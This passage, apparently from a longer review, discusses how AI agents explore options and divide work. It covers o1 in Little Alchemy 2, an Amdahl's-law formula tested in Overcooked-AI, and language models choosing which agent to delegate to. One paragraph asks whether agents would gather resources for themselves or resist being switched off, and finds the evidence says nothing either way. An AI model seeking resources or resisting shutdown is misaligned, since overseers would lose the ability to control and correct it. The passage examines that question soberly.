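Ye's models are the most recent in these experiments, but stronger ones have appeared since. Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5, GPT-4o and o1 are considerably older or smaller, so their scores are weak evidence of what the best agents can now do.

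### Options in a game and an agent's own future

These experiments don't show whether an agent would gather resources for itself or let people switch it off. The researchers supplied the options, and an agent that neglected them lost only points. In *Little Alchemy 2*, o1 favored elements that it could combine into many others, more strongly than people did. Any good player would favor them, because the aim was to make as many elements as possible, so this doesn't show that o1 generally prefers to keep its options open. Settling early also doesn't suggest that an agent would accept shutdown, because a specialist can lose more from being shut down than a generalist can.

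### Specialists and generalists in a kitchen

A team of agents can stay flexible by having every member do every job, or it can divide the jobs among specialists. Mieczkowski, Mon-Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Multi-Agent Specialization via Task Parallelizability*, offer a formula for predicting which will happen. It adapts Amdahl's law, a rule from computing about how much faster a job gets when several processors share it. If a second generalist joins the first, the work speeds up by a factor of

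S = 1 / Σ (fᵢ / sᵢ),

where fᵢ is the share of the total time that subtask *i* takes, and sᵢ is 2 if both agents can do that subtask at once and 1 if they can't. When S is close to 2, two generalists can work side by side. When it is close to 1, they get in each other's way, and the agents should specialize.

The researchers tested this in Overcooked-AI, a game in which two agents make soup. Suppose fetching an onion takes 4 steps, cooking 10, fetching a bowl 3 and serving 3. Apart from the cooking time, these figures are invented. With only one pot and nothing else scarce, the agents can share everything except the cooking, which is half the work. S is then 1/(0.5 + 0.25), or 1.33. With a second pot, S is 2.

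The formula doesn't give the speed of a specialist team, so we have to estimate it separately. If one agent minds the pot while the other does all the fetching and serving, and handovers take 2 steps, they finish a soup every 12 steps. One agent alone takes 20 steps, so the specialists are 1.67 times as fast. That is faster than the generalists when there is one pot, but slower when there are two.

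This comparison is unfair to the generalists because the formula assumes they never work on different subtasks at the same time. If they took turns, with one cooking while the other fetched and served, they could finish a soup every 10 steps even with one pot. Mieczkowski and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. They also assume the agents are equally capable and can switch tasks without penalty, which leaves out the gains from practice and the losses from changeovers that matter so much in factories.

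The experiment used pairs of small game-playing agents, not language models, trained in 3,200 different kitchens. Each pair received a specialization score from 0, if both agents did the same mix of actions, to 1, if they had no actions in common. Pairs specialized less where the formula predicted a larger speed-up, with a correlation of −0.49. A classifier based on the formula correctly predicted whether a pair would specialize 74.2 percent of the time, but about 75 percent of pairs specialized, so guessing "specialist" every time would have done just as well.

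A second experiment kept all the kitchens the same size. The correlation strengthened to −0.67 and the accuracy rose to 90.9 percent, compared with 58 percent for always guessing "specialist". The detailed scores match 10 correct predictions out of 11, so the test may have been very small.

Agents also specialized more as their environment became more complex, even where generalists would in theory have been faster. The researchers attribute this to narrow roles being easier to learn. If so, some pairs specialized because they never found the faster generalist strategy, and the fact that a team divides its labor is weak evidence that doing so is best.

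Language models working in teams also have to discover which member is good at what. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026), an agent chose 50 times which of two other agents to give a job to. Over 30 runs, the bandit algorithm UCB mostly found the better agent and kept using it. The language models usually settled on one agent within the first few rounds, and often stayed with the worse one to the end.
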